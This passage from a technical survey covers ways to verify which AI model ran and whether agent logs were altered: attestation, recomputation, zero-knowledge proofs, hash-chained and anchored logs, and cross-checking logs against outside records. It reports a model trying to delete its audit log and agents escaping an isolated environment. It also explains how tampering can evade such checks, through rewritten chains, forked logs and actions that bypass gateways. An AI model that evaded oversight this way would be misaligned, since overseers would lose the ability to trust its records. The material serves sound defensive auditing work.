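The TEE runs on an ordinary processor, which may add numbers in a different order from the GPU and so round them differently. The differences are especially large in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI with only eight binary digits of precision. An honest provider would fail a test that demanded identical results, so AFTUNE accepts a block if

‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ ≤ τ

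where y is the recorded output, ŷ is the recomputed one, ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector, and τ is the tolerance.

A dishonest provider could try to hide changes within the tolerance. Jin and colleagues searched for the smallest changes to a model's activations that would alter its prediction. In bfloat16, many of these changes were no larger than normal rounding differences, so no tolerance τ could separate the two. In float32, rounding differences were three to four orders of magnitude smaller, well below any harmful change they found, so they recommend float32 as the minimum for checking answers. For training, bfloat16 was enough because harmful changes to the weights had to be much larger than the rounding differences.

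#### Cost and chance of detection

Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on 2,048 samples took 115 seconds without AFTUNE and 128 to 147 seconds with it, depending on the block size. For Llama-3.1-8B, the time rose from 63 seconds to between 74 and 86. Overall, the slowdown was 11% to 36%. These runs used a simple optimiser. Switching to AdamW, a common choice for language models, raised the slowdown for Llama-3.1-8B from 21% to 33% at one block size.

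Storage may be a bigger obstacle. The same runs produced 131 to 304 GB of records, and at that rate a job with 100,000 samples would produce about 6 to 15 TB. Checking one block in the TEE took between 21 seconds and two minutes.

When the two language models answered questions, recording added 4% to 15% to their response time and required 0.8 to 3.8 MB per request. These runs appear to have used bfloat16, the default in the experiments. A provider that switched to float32 to make the checks reliable would also need twice the memory for its weights.

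If a provider tampers with k of N blocks and the customer checks n at random, the chance of catching it is

P = 1 − C(N−k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 100 of 1,000 blocks altered, checking ten gives a 65% chance. With only one altered, it gives a 1% chance. Brief, concentrated tampering is therefore hard to catch. For Llama-3.1-8B, checking 30% of blocks had a 51% chance of revealing a change to a fifth of the weights at a single step, or 76% with smaller blocks.

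An investigator usually knows which answer is in dispute, so they can have every block of that request checked instead of a sample. This works only if the provider still has the recorded activations and the weights.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of test results

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation on hidden data gave a stated result, without revealing the data or requiring trust in any hardware. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) proposes such proofs for developers' test results. The developer commits to its private weights, runs the model on a public set of questions, and proves that those weights produced the answers. Anyone can then check the claimed score. Applying that score to the model customers use would also require evidence that the provider serves the committed weights.

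Such proofs used to be very slow. Jin and colleagues justify using TEEs partly by citing zkLLM, a 2024 system that needed up to 15 minutes per token (a word or part of one) with a 13-billion-parameter model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM at 388 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model, plus 2.4 seconds for the verifier. The paper's method cuts verification to 12 milliseconds by checking paths through the network instead of the whole calculation, but it can miss tampering outside those paths.

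Newer systems have weakened the objection that proving is too expensive. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved every layer of a 32-billion-parameter model's work on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost about 6.4 cents. A test with 1,000 questions of that length would take about 26 hours and cost $64. However, Sable suits only open models, because its proofs are not zero-knowledge and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights.

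Solberg also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that keeps the weights hidden. On one H100, it processed about 111 tokens per second with Llama 4 Maverick, which uses 16.15 billion of its 400.7 billion parameters for each token. It worked on passages of 1,024 tokens and by default proves only the next token, which might suit a multiple-choice test but not a long answer. According to Song, its proving time per GPU is about 71 to 93 times what an ordinary deployment needs to read the same prompt.

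| System | Largest language model tested | Measured cost | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Model Environment | 9 billion parameters | About a minute at startup, then under 0.2% | Yes |
| AFTUNE | 14 billion | 4–15% longer responses, plus later checks | Yes |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | Up to 15 minutes for one token | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | About 111 tokens per second | Yes |

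The attestation tests in the table used smaller models than the proofs did because Duddu and He wanted the main model and the two that screen its answers to fit on one GPU. They expect connected GPUs to support larger models, but did not test this. Attestation takes much less computation per answer than a proof, and a provider could leave it on for all its traffic. Proofs take dozens of times as much computation as running the model, so they are more realistic for a published test score or a few disputed answers.

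Proofs of training cover less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving a 512-token training challenge takes 16 to 131 seconds for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, not counting the time to commit to the weights. A full fine-tuning run has thousands of such steps.

#### Proofs about a slightly different model

A proof requires each calculation to have exactly one correct result, but rounding varies in ordinary model arithmetic. Sable and FlashProve therefore replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. Sable's version had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in one text collection. On two standard tests, its scores for two Qwen3 models were within 1.7 points of the originals. These differences might be small enough for a published score, but a single different token can change an agent's next action. The proof covers the answers users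 receive only if the provider also serves the whole-number version.

Song makes this objection and proposes proving random samples of the calculation as the server performed it, with a margin for rounding. By default, a provider could get just under half of the work wrong on every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% requires 6.6 times as many samples. Song's fullest published test used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

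Investigators who have the preserved weights may not need a proof. Solberg describes TOPLOC, a method in which the provider stores a small fingerprint of the activations with each answer. An investigator with the weights, the full prompt and the stored fingerprints could repeat the calculation and check whether the fingerprints approximately match. Customers of a closed model cannot do this because they lack the weights.

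### Keys, physical access and faulty software

Song objects that attestation only moves trust from the provider to the chip maker, whose keys, firmware and defences all have to be sound. It also ties the provider to certain chips, and Song notes that it does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Attestation is still an improvement when the main concern is a dishonest provider, because the provider cannot forge the maker's signature alone. When an Intel processor is used with an NVIDIA GPU, both have to be sound, because a false statement from either could hide a substitution. For an important result, an auditor could repeat the test on hardware from different makers.

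Physical access is a more serious problem, because the provider often owns the building. Published attacks show that someone with access to a server can defeat a TEE's protections, in some cases recovering the keys used to sign attestations. Chip makers generally treat such attacks as outside the TEE's guarantees, and attacks on the TEE are also out of scope for Duddu and He and for Jin and colleagues. Providers can reduce the risk by placing the machines in a data centre run by another company, with inspections and sealed cases. A chip maker can also revoke a compromised chip's keys. Investigators then need dated copies of earlier statements to tell which ones predate the attack.

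Weights can also change in memory without an attacker. In bfloat16, a weight of 0.015625 becomes about 5 × 10³⁶ if the highest bit of its exponent flips, and the model may start producing nonsense. If the weight's lowest bit flips instead, its value changes by less than 1% and probably nobody notices. Either way, the startup digest and all later signatures remain valid. Data-centre GPUs usually have error-correcting memory, which repairs most single-bit errors. The serving software can also hash the weights again at intervals, using GPU hashing like Gan and Ghodsi's to save time. If the digests before and after a test match, no lasting change occurred during it, though a temporary one could have. AFTUNE's method can also help, because repeating the calculation from stored weights would reveal a large enough error in the original run.

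None of these measures helps if the approved software is wrong. Suppose a bug makes the serving code hash the weights in one folder and load them from another. The processor still measures the code correctly and the measurement matches the published value, but the signed statement names a model that never ran. The developer can make such bugs easier to find by keeping the code short, publishing it, and letting outsiders build it themselves and check that they get the same measurement. If someone finds the bug a year later, the archived measurements will show which answers came from the faulty version.

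Mathematical proofs have a similar weakness. According to Solberg, FlashProve's developers used a proof checker to verify the reasoning behind their protocol but only tested the programs that carry it out.

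## Logs in which later changes can be detected

Even if investigators know which weights were running, they need the log to learn what the model did with its tools, and someone may have edited that log. Brömme (2026) cites attempts to alter transcripts in the July incident and argues in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that evidence about agents should not rest only on records the agents can influence.

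Most tamper-evident logs combine a hash chain that links the entries in order, a Merkle tree that makes them quick to check, and an anchor that records the log's state with an outside party.

### Linking each entry to the one before

In a hash chain, entry i stores the digest of entry i − 1:

prev_i = H(e_(i−1))

The digest covers the whole previous entry, including the digest stored inside it, so each entry depends on all the earlier ones. According to Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, the technique originated with Haber and Stornetta, who used it to date digital documents. A harness that logs five actions by an agent would write:

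| Entry | Action | Stored digest |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | Opens the project folder | None |
| e2 | Reads the settings | H(e1) |
| e3 | Deletes a customer table | H(e2) |
| e4 | Runs the tests | H(e3) |
| e5 | Reports success | H(e4) |

If someone changes e3 to "Reads a customer table", its digest changes, but e4 still stores the old one, so anyone who recomputes the digests will find the mismatch. Removing e3 can also be detected, because the digest stored in e4 does not match the digest of e2.

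A change to e5 causes no mismatch because no later entry stores its digest. Someone could therefore alter or remove the final report, and the digests stored in the remaining entries would still match.

Hash functions are public, so a person who can rewrite the whole file can also repair the chain. After changing e3, they put its new digest into e4, which changes e4, and then put e4's new digest into e5. All five entries are now consistent. A chain on its own therefore reveals accidents and careless edits, but not changes by an attacker who recomputes the later digests.

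### Keys that change after every entry

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a method that protects entries written before an attacker captures the logging machine. Their conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the steps. Before the log begins, the logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret key, A_0. To write entry j, the logging machine:

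1. encrypts the data and extends the hash chain to a new value, Y_j;
2. computes a tag, Z_j = MAC(A_j, Y_j), which nobody can produce without the key A_j;
3. replaces the key with A_(j+1) = H(A_j) and erases A_j.

An intruder who breaks in just after entry 500 finds A_501 and can compute every later key, but none of the earlier ones, because hash functions are infeasible to reverse. They therefore cannot alter entry 300 and give it a valid tag. They can delete it, but the trusted machine can derive every key from A_0 and will detect the gap when it next receives the log. The trusted machine also has a record that the log exists, so the intruder cannot delete the whole file and claim that there never was one.

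This method has a small gap, because an intruder who takes control before the machine erases A_500 can also forge entry 500.

Schneier and Kelsey also state that no security measure can protect entries written after the takeover. This limit applies to every design in this section, and Bindschaedler and colleagues accept it for their recorder. An investigator who finds that a break-in happened at 14:00 can rely on the entries up to 14:00, if the tags are valid, but needs other evidence for anything later. Estimating the time of the break-in is therefore an important part of reading the log.

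Schneier and Kelsey wrote for machines that were often offline, such as electronic wallets. They say a machine with a fast, reliable connection should just send each entry to the trusted machine as it is written. Servers that run AI agents usually have such a connection, so this is a sensible first step for most developers. An agent that later takes over the server cannot reach the entries already sent, provided it has no credentials for the trusted machine.

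Sending the entries to another machine does not settle a dispute involving the operator, who may run both machines. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the trusted machine knows every key, so it could forge the whole log. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces an email in which Kelsey credits Jason Holt with extending the idea to digital signatures, which Kelsey calls far more practical. With signatures, people can check a log without being able to forge it.

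### Short proofs for long logs

To confirm that an old entry belongs to a hash chain, an auditor has to follow the chain from that entry to the latest one. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimate that this could take 800 MB of data for a log with 80 million events. Their tree-shaped log needed 3 KB for the same check.

The tree is a Merkle tree with log entries at its leaves, so an inclusion proof works as it did for the four archived files. To prove that e6 belongs to a log of eight entries, the operator supplies e6 and the digests d5, d78 and d1234. The auditor hashes e6, combines the result with each supplied digest in turn, and compares the final digest with the published root. A proof for a log of a million entries contains about 20 digests, which take up about 640 bytes.

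A log keeps growing and its root changes with every entry, so the auditor also needs to know that a new root covers the same old entries. Suppose the auditor kept the root of the first four entries, d1234. When the log reaches eight entries, the operator supplies d5678, the digest covering the last four. The auditor computes H(d1234 ‖ d5678) and compares it with the new root. A match shows that the first four entries are unchanged, even though the auditor has not seen them. Crosby and Wallach call this an incremental proof, and it is known in later systems as a consistency proof. It takes a few more digests when the old entries do not exactly fill the left half of the new hash tree.

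Crosby and Wallach never trust the log server. The programs that report events receive a signed root in return and must pass it to auditors immediately, before anyone can persuade them to help hide an event. The auditors then demand proofs from the server, which Crosby and Wallach consider essential. Their prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware computed the signatures.

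Their approach moves the limit that Schneier and Kelsey described. A hostile log server cannot change an event it has already acknowledged without detection. But a hostile program can still report false events, and the server will store them as reported. In an agent system, the harness is usually the program that reports events, so it is the part developers most need to protect.

Certificate Transparency put such logs into use across the web. Browsers rely on certificates to confirm that they have reached the right website, and the logs let website owners spot wrongly issued certificates. A log gives each submitter a signed timestamp. According to the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft from the body that develops internet standards, anyone who has seen a timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, which shows that the certificate is in the log. If the log cannot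 supply one, that is evidence that it has not operated correctly.

### Why a log needs an anchor

Neither a chain nor a tree protects against an operator who rewrites the log from the beginning. In the five-entry example, the operator could replace e3, recompute every digest and sign the new root with the genuine key, and all the internal checks would pass.

An auditor can detect the change only by comparing the log with a record of its earlier state that the operator cannot alter. Suppose the operator deposited the root of e1 to e4 with an outside party on Monday and rewrote e3 on Tuesday. An auditor who recomputes the root from the first four entries of the current log will find that it differs from Monday's. If the operator had rewritten e3 before Monday's deposit, the deposited root would match the false version.

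An anchor also exposes a forked log. An operator could keep two versions with the same beginning and show one to a regulator and the other to a customer. Each would be consistent on its own, but at most one can match a given anchor.

Schneier and Kelsey proposed an early form of anchoring in which several machines regularly enter each other's current chain values in their own logs. An intruder would then have to change the other logs to rewrite one without detection. They also described how someone could read out a digest, shortened to 20 digits, where only a telephone is available.

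Brömme points out that an anchor shows only that a digest existed by a certain moment, not when the event happened. If two agents anchor their own actions, network delays may also cause the anchors to arrive in the wrong order. To determine which action led to another, investigators need sequence numbers and explicit links between events in the log itself.

An operator can still freely rewrite entries made since the last anchor. Brömme suggests immediately anchoring important events, such as human approvals or changes to an agent's privileges, and anchoring routine events in batches.

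### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues combined a chain, a tree and an anchor in the Agent Flight Recorder. For each action, it stores:

- the action that the model proposed;
- the safety rules that the framework checked, and their verdicts;
- any human approval;
- the command that ran;
- its effects;
- the material that the agent had read;
- the versions of the code;
- the agent that delegated the task, if there was one.

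The recorder leaves out the chain of thought, partly because its form varies between models and partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. Developers who can record this reasoning for investigators would need to seal it separately.

After every 100 events in the main tests, the recorder computes a Merkle root for the batch, M_t, and joins it to the result for the previous batch:

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_(t−1))

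It posts only R_t and a link to the previous value on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. If someone deletes an entire batch, the next value no longer follows from those that remain. The operator keeps the events and can encrypt each one with a separate key. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand then receives only the keys to those three and cannot decrypt the rest.

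#### What the tests detected

Bindschaedler and colleagues generated a log of 10,000 synthetic events and tampered with it at ten positions: eight spread through the log, plus the last two entries. They raised no false alarms and detected these shares of the changes:

| Change | Chain only | Chain and Merkle batches | With anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
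| Reordered entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forked log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% detection rate depends on which ten entries were changed. The chain missed only the change to the final entry. It would detect nothing if an attacker always edited the newest entry, and would miss about one change in 10,000 if the attacker edited entries at random.

Merkle batches detected changes to the final entry because the recorder had already computed a root for that entry's batch. The log's 10,000 entries divided evenly into batches of 100, so none were waiting for a batch to fill. In a running log, up to 99 of the newest entries could be waiting without a root.

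The edits in these tests also left the later digests unchanged. A capable attacker would recompute them, producing a forked log. The bottom row of the table therefore best indicates how the recorder would perform against a determined operator, and only anchoring worked in that case.

The recorder also made the log easier to search. In one planted incident, a text search of an ordinary log for safety-rule checks returned 79 matches, but only one was relevant. A search of the recorder's structured fields returned only the relevant match. The researchers wrote the queries and planted the failures themselves, so investigators on a real case might see a smaller benefit.

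#### What it costs

The median time to record an event was about 48 microseconds (millionths of a second), compared with 20 for plain logging without any protection. Bindschaedler and colleagues present the full 48 as added time. Either figure is short compared with a typical tool call. About one event in 100 took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to close a batch and prepare a blockchain transaction, which a production system could do in the background. Each event took up 512 bytes instead of 272.

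One estimate of the price of anchoring multiplies the work measured in 100 test-network transactions by assumed fees. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on the Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a layer-2 network, which bundles transactions before settling them on Ethereum. Smaller batches cost more but leave fewer entries exposed. For an agent that performs one action per second, batches of ten would shorten the exposed period from 100 seconds to ten and raise the layer-2 price to $22.95. Changes in fees or in the price of ether, the currency in which users pay them, can alter these figures considerably.

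Most of the evidence comes from synthetic workloads. The researchers also replayed five real runs of a coding agent, but these contained only 38 events and tested recording speed, not tamper detection. The only anchor they tested was a blockchain. Their results show that detecting a forked log requires an anchor, but not that the anchor has to be a blockchain, since any outside record of the same roots would have revealed the same mismatches.

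### Whom people have to trust

The main difference between anchors is who could defeat them. The table extends a comparison by Bindschaedler and colleagues.

| Anchor | What people have to trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signed digest sent to outsiders | The holder of the signing key, and recipients who keep their copies | The signer can send different digests to different people |
| Timestamping authority | The authority's key and clock | It may date two conflicting versions |
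| Transparency log with outside witnesses | That the log's operator and enough witnesses do not collude | It needs witnesses that stay active |
| Locked storage | The storage provider and whoever sets the locking rules | It does not convince people who distrust them |
| Public blockchain | That the network keeps running and nobody rewrites its history | Checkers must know which account is genuine |

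Signed digests are often the simplest choice, and cloud companies already offer them. Amazon's CloudTrail, for example, produces them for logs of activity in a customer's account. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that these digests don't help when Amazon itself is a party to a dispute.

A timestamping authority receives only a digest of the log, adds the time, and signs both. An operator could therefore obtain valid timestamps for two versions of the same log on the same day and later present whichever one it preferred. The timestamps would prove that both versions existed, but an investigator shown only one would have no reason to look for the other.

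Transparency logs make later changes harder to hide by publishing every digest in one list. The operator could still show different lists to different readers, which is called a split view. Seyedkazemi Ardebili writes that Certificate Transparency identified this risk but left the remedy to later work, and that Syta and colleagues provided one, a protocol for independent witnesses.

A witness keeps the last root it approved. Transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* explains that when the log presents a new root, the witness checks a consistency proof and signs only if the new version extends the old one. To prevent split views, the specification *tlog cosignature* recommends that readers require signatures from a quorum, a minimum number of witnesses, before accepting an inclusion proof. With five witnesses and a quorum of three, a log could not get enough signatures for two conflicting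 roots unless at least one witness signed both.

Valsorda, who builds such logs, says that newer ones protect against split views better than Certificate Transparency does. Their users also check inclusion proofs, whereas users of Certificate Transparency rely on the log's signed timestamps. It is less clear whether there are enough dependable witnesses. Transparency.dev lists test witnesses run by Google's TrustFabric team, which was still preparing its production witness.

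### For and against public blockchains

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that blockchains are most useful when the parties have not agreed on a neutral record-keeper before a dispute. This can easily happen with agents, because one company's agent may act on another's systems without any contract between the two companies. For example, Hugging Face and OpenAI could hardly have agreed in advance on how to record an intrusion that neither expected. With a blockchain anchor, anyone with an entry and its proof can check them without relying on either company.

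Some prior agreement is still necessary, because a checker has to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues expect operators to announce the account elsewhere, for example in a signed statement. Operators have to do this before any incident, because an operator with two accounts could otherwise anchor a different history from each and afterwards announce only the account with the more convenient history.

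The alternatives also may not require more agreement than a blockchain. An operator can submit digests to a public transparency log without asking anybody, and a court can decide years later whether the log and its witnesses are credible. The court would have to make a similar judgement about a blockchain. A large blockchain does have the advantage that fewer people could plausibly corrupt it, which may matter when one party is a government or a very large company.

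Many layer-2 blockchain networks depend on a single computer, the sequencer, to order transactions. If it fails or rejects a transaction, users can submit directly to the underlying blockchain, but log entries remain unanchored in the meantime. With any kind of anchor, an operator might also delay anchoring on purpose, so somebody has to watch for late anchors.

Supporters of blockchain anchoring make fairly modest claims for it. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when two parties have agreed on an auditor. Brömme, who proposes a blockchain design without testing it, says that other anchors could serve the same purpose if their assumptions are explicit.

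A root is only 32 bytes long, so an operator can send the same root to a timestamping authority, a witnessed log and a blockchain at little extra cost. Somebody would then have to defeat all three to rewrite the log unnoticed. A developer that already has an outside auditor can get much of the benefit by sending the auditor a signed root every few minutes, and can start immediately.

### Keeping the log away from the agent

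Anchors protect entries only after somebody has written them correctly. Two other designs from 2026 differ in how far they separate the agent from the software that writes and signs its log.

NovaFabric, by Seyedkazemi Ardebili, packages the record of a whole agent run into a folder that an outside party should be able to verify with standard tools. In its larger version, a separate collector program signs events in batches. The finished record is then signed again, timestamped by an outside authority and added to a Merkle log, whose roots independent witnesses can sign. The design can also keep the record in locked storage, so it combines most of the anchors in the table above.

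In tests, its verification software detected each of the three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried and rejected the records. No independent party has yet tested the method for outside verification, and he describes the software as experimental.

The collector signs the events so that signing does not slow the agent down. The events stay unsigned in temporary storage on the agent's machine until the collector reads them, so an agent that can write to this storage could change them before they are signed. Seyedkazemi Ardebili states that verification depends on trusting the collector, the temporary storage and the software that captures events. It also depends on trusting the person who holds the signing key, who could sign a false record.

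*AIAUTHZ* (Kodathala, 2026) keeps the log on a separate machine from the start. Its system, aiAuthZ, is a gateway that decides whether an agent may make each tool call, and the agent has no credentials for the machine that runs the gateway. The gateway adds every decision to a hash chain. Each row contains the decision, a sequence number, the previous row's digest, and a new digest that covers all three. A checking program recomputes the chain from the first row and reports the first break, identifying it as a missing number, a wrong link or altered content.

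In one of four live tests, a model tried to delete the audit log, and the gateway's access rules blocked the call. Someone with full control of the gateway's database could still rewrite the whole chain, and Kodathala says that only an outside anchor would reveal the change. The gateway can report its latest digest for this purpose, but the operator has to arrange for it to be deposited elsewhere.

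The system also provides weaker evidence against its operator, because users authenticate their messages with a secret key that the gateway holds too. The operator could therefore create a message and attribute it to a user. Kodathala recommends public-key signatures where outsiders need proof that does not depend on trusting the operator.

An agent that takes over its own machine cannot edit the gateway's log or write to it directly, though it may be able to act through tools that bypass the gateway. By default, the gateway only decides whether to allow a call, and software on the agent's side carries it out. The gateway's log is therefore good evidence of what the agent asked to do and whether the gateway allowed it, but investigators need records from the affected systems to find out what happened next.

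## What an unaltered log can still leave out

Integrity does not guarantee completeness. A log can pass every check for later changes even though its most important event is missing.

Gaps can arise without any attempt to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts only one tool call at a time. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hearsay* that when a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the saved records lacked 37 of the 412 tool calls the model had sent, and nothing in the records indicated that anything was missing. SWE-agent had rejected nearly all of the missing calls, so the gaps matter less to someone repairing files than to someone studying what the model tried to do.

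A log entry can also record too little to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a call to a database but omits the query and the data returned. An investigator then knows that the agent used the database but cannot tell whether it read one customer's address or copied the whole table.

Agents' own summaries omit far more than their logs do. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared 5,115 agent sessions with the reports the agents wrote about them. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the session's actions. This is no sign of dishonesty, since a summary should be shorter than a log, but investigators cannot use the summary in place of the log.

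### Two histories with the same log

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that checking the log alone can never fill such gaps. In their invented example, a firm states that a person approves every external email its document agent sends. They narrow this to a checkable claim that, for every email with an attachment the agent sent outside the firm in March, a signed-in person approved the recipient and the attachment in advance.

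Three systems keep relevant records. The agent writes its own log. An authorisation server records each approval as a grant, a permission for a particular action. A mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, records deliveries.

An agent's signed, hash-chained log passes verification and contains three emails, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log did not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no grant for the fourth email, but the auditor cannot yet say that the agent broke the rule, because nobody has established who sent it. A record of which program connected to the gateway could establish that.

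Without the gateway, the auditor would not even know there was a question. Suppose that the three logged emails, e1 to e3, all had valid grants. Two histories fit the log:

| | What the agent sent | Is the claim true? | What its log contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| History 1 | e1, e2, e3 | Yes | e1, e2, e3 |
| History 2 | e1, e2, e3, and e4 without a grant | No | e1, e2, e3 |

Any rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict in both histories. The claim is true in History 1 and false in History 2, so neither "supported" nor "contradicted" is correct in both. A sound rule, one that never confirms a false claim or rejects a true one, can therefore only return "undecidable".

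Signatures and anchors cannot distinguish the two histories, because the agent signs the same three entries in both and the anchor holds a digest of those same entries. A longer log has the same problem. Even if 10,000 entries all comply with the policy, the agent could have taken one more action that violated it and was not logged.

The argument applies whenever a violation could occur without changing any independent record that the auditor reads. The independent records must therefore cover the kind of action in the claim. For example, a mail gateway's log cannot support a claim that the agent never uploaded files to a website.

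### Why one violation is enough

In the same case, the gateway's records show that the agent sent a document to a press address on 6 March. The authorisation server's log is complete for the relevant period and contains no grant for that email. Together, these records show that the email went out without a grant, which is enough to disprove the claim that every email had one.

The agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under a user's account. Zhao and colleagues don't count this as approval, because the agent's own software recorded it and the policy requires a grant from the server.

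The refutation depends on the server's log being complete. During a storage migration, the server had lost the log for the hour when another email was sent. The missing grant could mean that nobody approved that email or that the approval record was lost, so the verdict is undecidable. The auditor can still report the lost log as a record-keeping failure.

The proofs assume that the agent and its operator may leave actions out of the log but never invent any. Real harnesses might do both. If entries can be invented, a claim is even harder to confirm, and an auditor can refute one only with outside evidence that the logged action took place. The gateway provides that evidence for the email to the press address.

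An auditor can therefore find missing entries by sampling deliveries from the gateway's log and looking for them in the agent's log. Sampling entries from the agent's log and looking them up at the gateway can reveal invented entries, but never missing ones.

### The test with 28 false records

Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues as evidence that a hash chain does not protect against a harness that writes false records. Dai and colleagues gave aider, a programming harness, a hash chain over its own record. In 14 runs they made it leave out the model's reply. In another 14 they made it add a statement, which the model never produced, that all the tests had passed.

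The hash chain verified on all 28 records, although each contained a falsehood. A log that the researchers kept outside the harness revealed the falsehood in every case. The chain's failure to detect the falsehoods was predictable, and the researchers knew in advance what was false, so the result is best read as a demonstration that an unaltered log can still contain false records. Harder tests of the outside log came later.

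Careful reading is not a good substitute for an outside log. In a separate test, Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and asked three language models and a panel of people whether each record had been altered:

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
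| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

The models correctly identified the programming fault that an agent had been working on 74% to 91% of the time. A reader can therefore learn a lot about a run from its record and still be unlikely to notice a careful alteration.

Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. Three had an append-only log, but the framework wrote it, and the other 13 had no such log. A language model did the audit and had to quote the code behind each verdict. A model from another company also found no framework that met the standard.

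### Adding a second writer

The remedy is to have a second system write its own record of the same actions. It could be a mail gateway, an authorisation server, or a gateway for tool calls like Kodathala's aiAuthZ. Dai and colleagues built theirs around two things that a harness has to do, which are to call the model and to act on its surroundings:

1. A proxy between the harness and the model saves every request and reply.
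2. A recorder in the test environment saves every process that starts, its exit code (a number that indicates success or failure), and every file that changes.
3. A program splits the harness's record into messages, tool calls and tool outputs.
4. It searches the harness's record for each item in the outside log. Anything it cannot find is an omission.
5. It searches the outside log for each item in the harness's record. Anything it cannot find is an invention or a rewrite.

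The program needs both searches, because the first would miss an invented success message and the second would miss a deleted reply. It also needs a list of exemptions, because some text legitimately appears on only one side, such as a notice the harness prints for the user.

The two searches found 64 of 66 alterations in 84 runs of three harnesses, with all the rules fixed beforehand. The second search raised no false alarms on the unaltered records. The first did flag tool calls missing from SWE-agent's unaltered records, but those gaps were real. When the researchers later added two more harnesses under the same rules, they found 52 of 56 alterations, and the second search again raised no false alarms.

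In a more hostile test, a model that knew the rules wrote 100 false entries over two rounds. The original check missed 35 of them, all through the same gap. A stricter version, finalized before the second round, caught all 50 entries in that round but wrongly flagged two of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

The system adds modest overhead. Apart from the rules for each record format, it takes about 230 lines of code. The outside log has to be at least 1.08 times the size of the records it checks, and in the researchers' version it was 2.78 times their size.

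Reconciliation works only if both records describe an action in enough detail to match it. Zhao and colleagues recommend giving each action an identifier that appears in every log. They also note that a current internet draft on agent identity lists seven minimum fields for an audit record but omits details such as an email's recipient. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for logs to include more, such as inputs, tool parameters, outputs, outcomes and the agent's reasoning. When several agents work together, it makes their coordinator responsible for keeping their logs consistent.

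### Actions that bypass the second writer

A second writer can record only the actions that reach it. If an agent has another way to send email, the message may be missing from both the agent's log and the gateway's, and the two logs will still match. Zhao and colleagues accept that no record can rule out an action that bypassed every recorded route.

Operators can reduce this risk by closing the other routes. Dai and colleagues ran each harness in a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and did not let it write to the proxy's log. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. However, the runs were programming tasks of at most seven minutes, and the agents in the July incident at OpenAI did break out of an isolated environment.

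A proxy on the model's connection can also miss false records. In one experiment, the harness wrote a false test result in its record and sent the same result to the model, so the proxy logged it too. The recorder in the test environment exposed the false result in all 11 runs where a test had failed, because the exit code still showed the failure. But an exit code doesn't show what the program printed, so a false version of a run's last output can go undetected if the harness never sends that output to the model and the exit code doesn't indicate that it was changed.

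An operator who runs both the agent and the gateway could install a gateway program that doesn't log certain actions. Running the gateway in a trusted execution environment makes its log more trustworthy, because auditors can use attestation to check which program wrote it. But if the agent sent an email through a different server, the gateway's log would omit it and the attestation would still be valid.

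Attestation is more useful if only the attested gateway holds the credentials that the outside system requires, because the agent then has to go through the gateway to act on that system. This still doesn't cover actions on other systems or on the agent's own machine.

Investigators can also check the operator against records that somebody else already keeps. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs and found that they matched the proxy's log byte for byte. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. Investigators should therefore request these copies early and not assume they will get a full set.

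### What an evaluation result needs for later checking

An evaluation is a claim about an agent too, for example that it completed 70% of a set of tasks or refused 99% of harmful requests. The score takes up a few bytes, but checking it later requires much more:

| What to keep | What a checker can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Digest of the model's weights, or a hosted model's exact version and the provider's request IDs | Tell whether another model or a quantised copy produced the score |
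| Versions of the harness, tools and approval rules | Tell whether a better score came from the model or the software around it |
| All prompts, including hidden instructions | Repeat the test or spot a hint |
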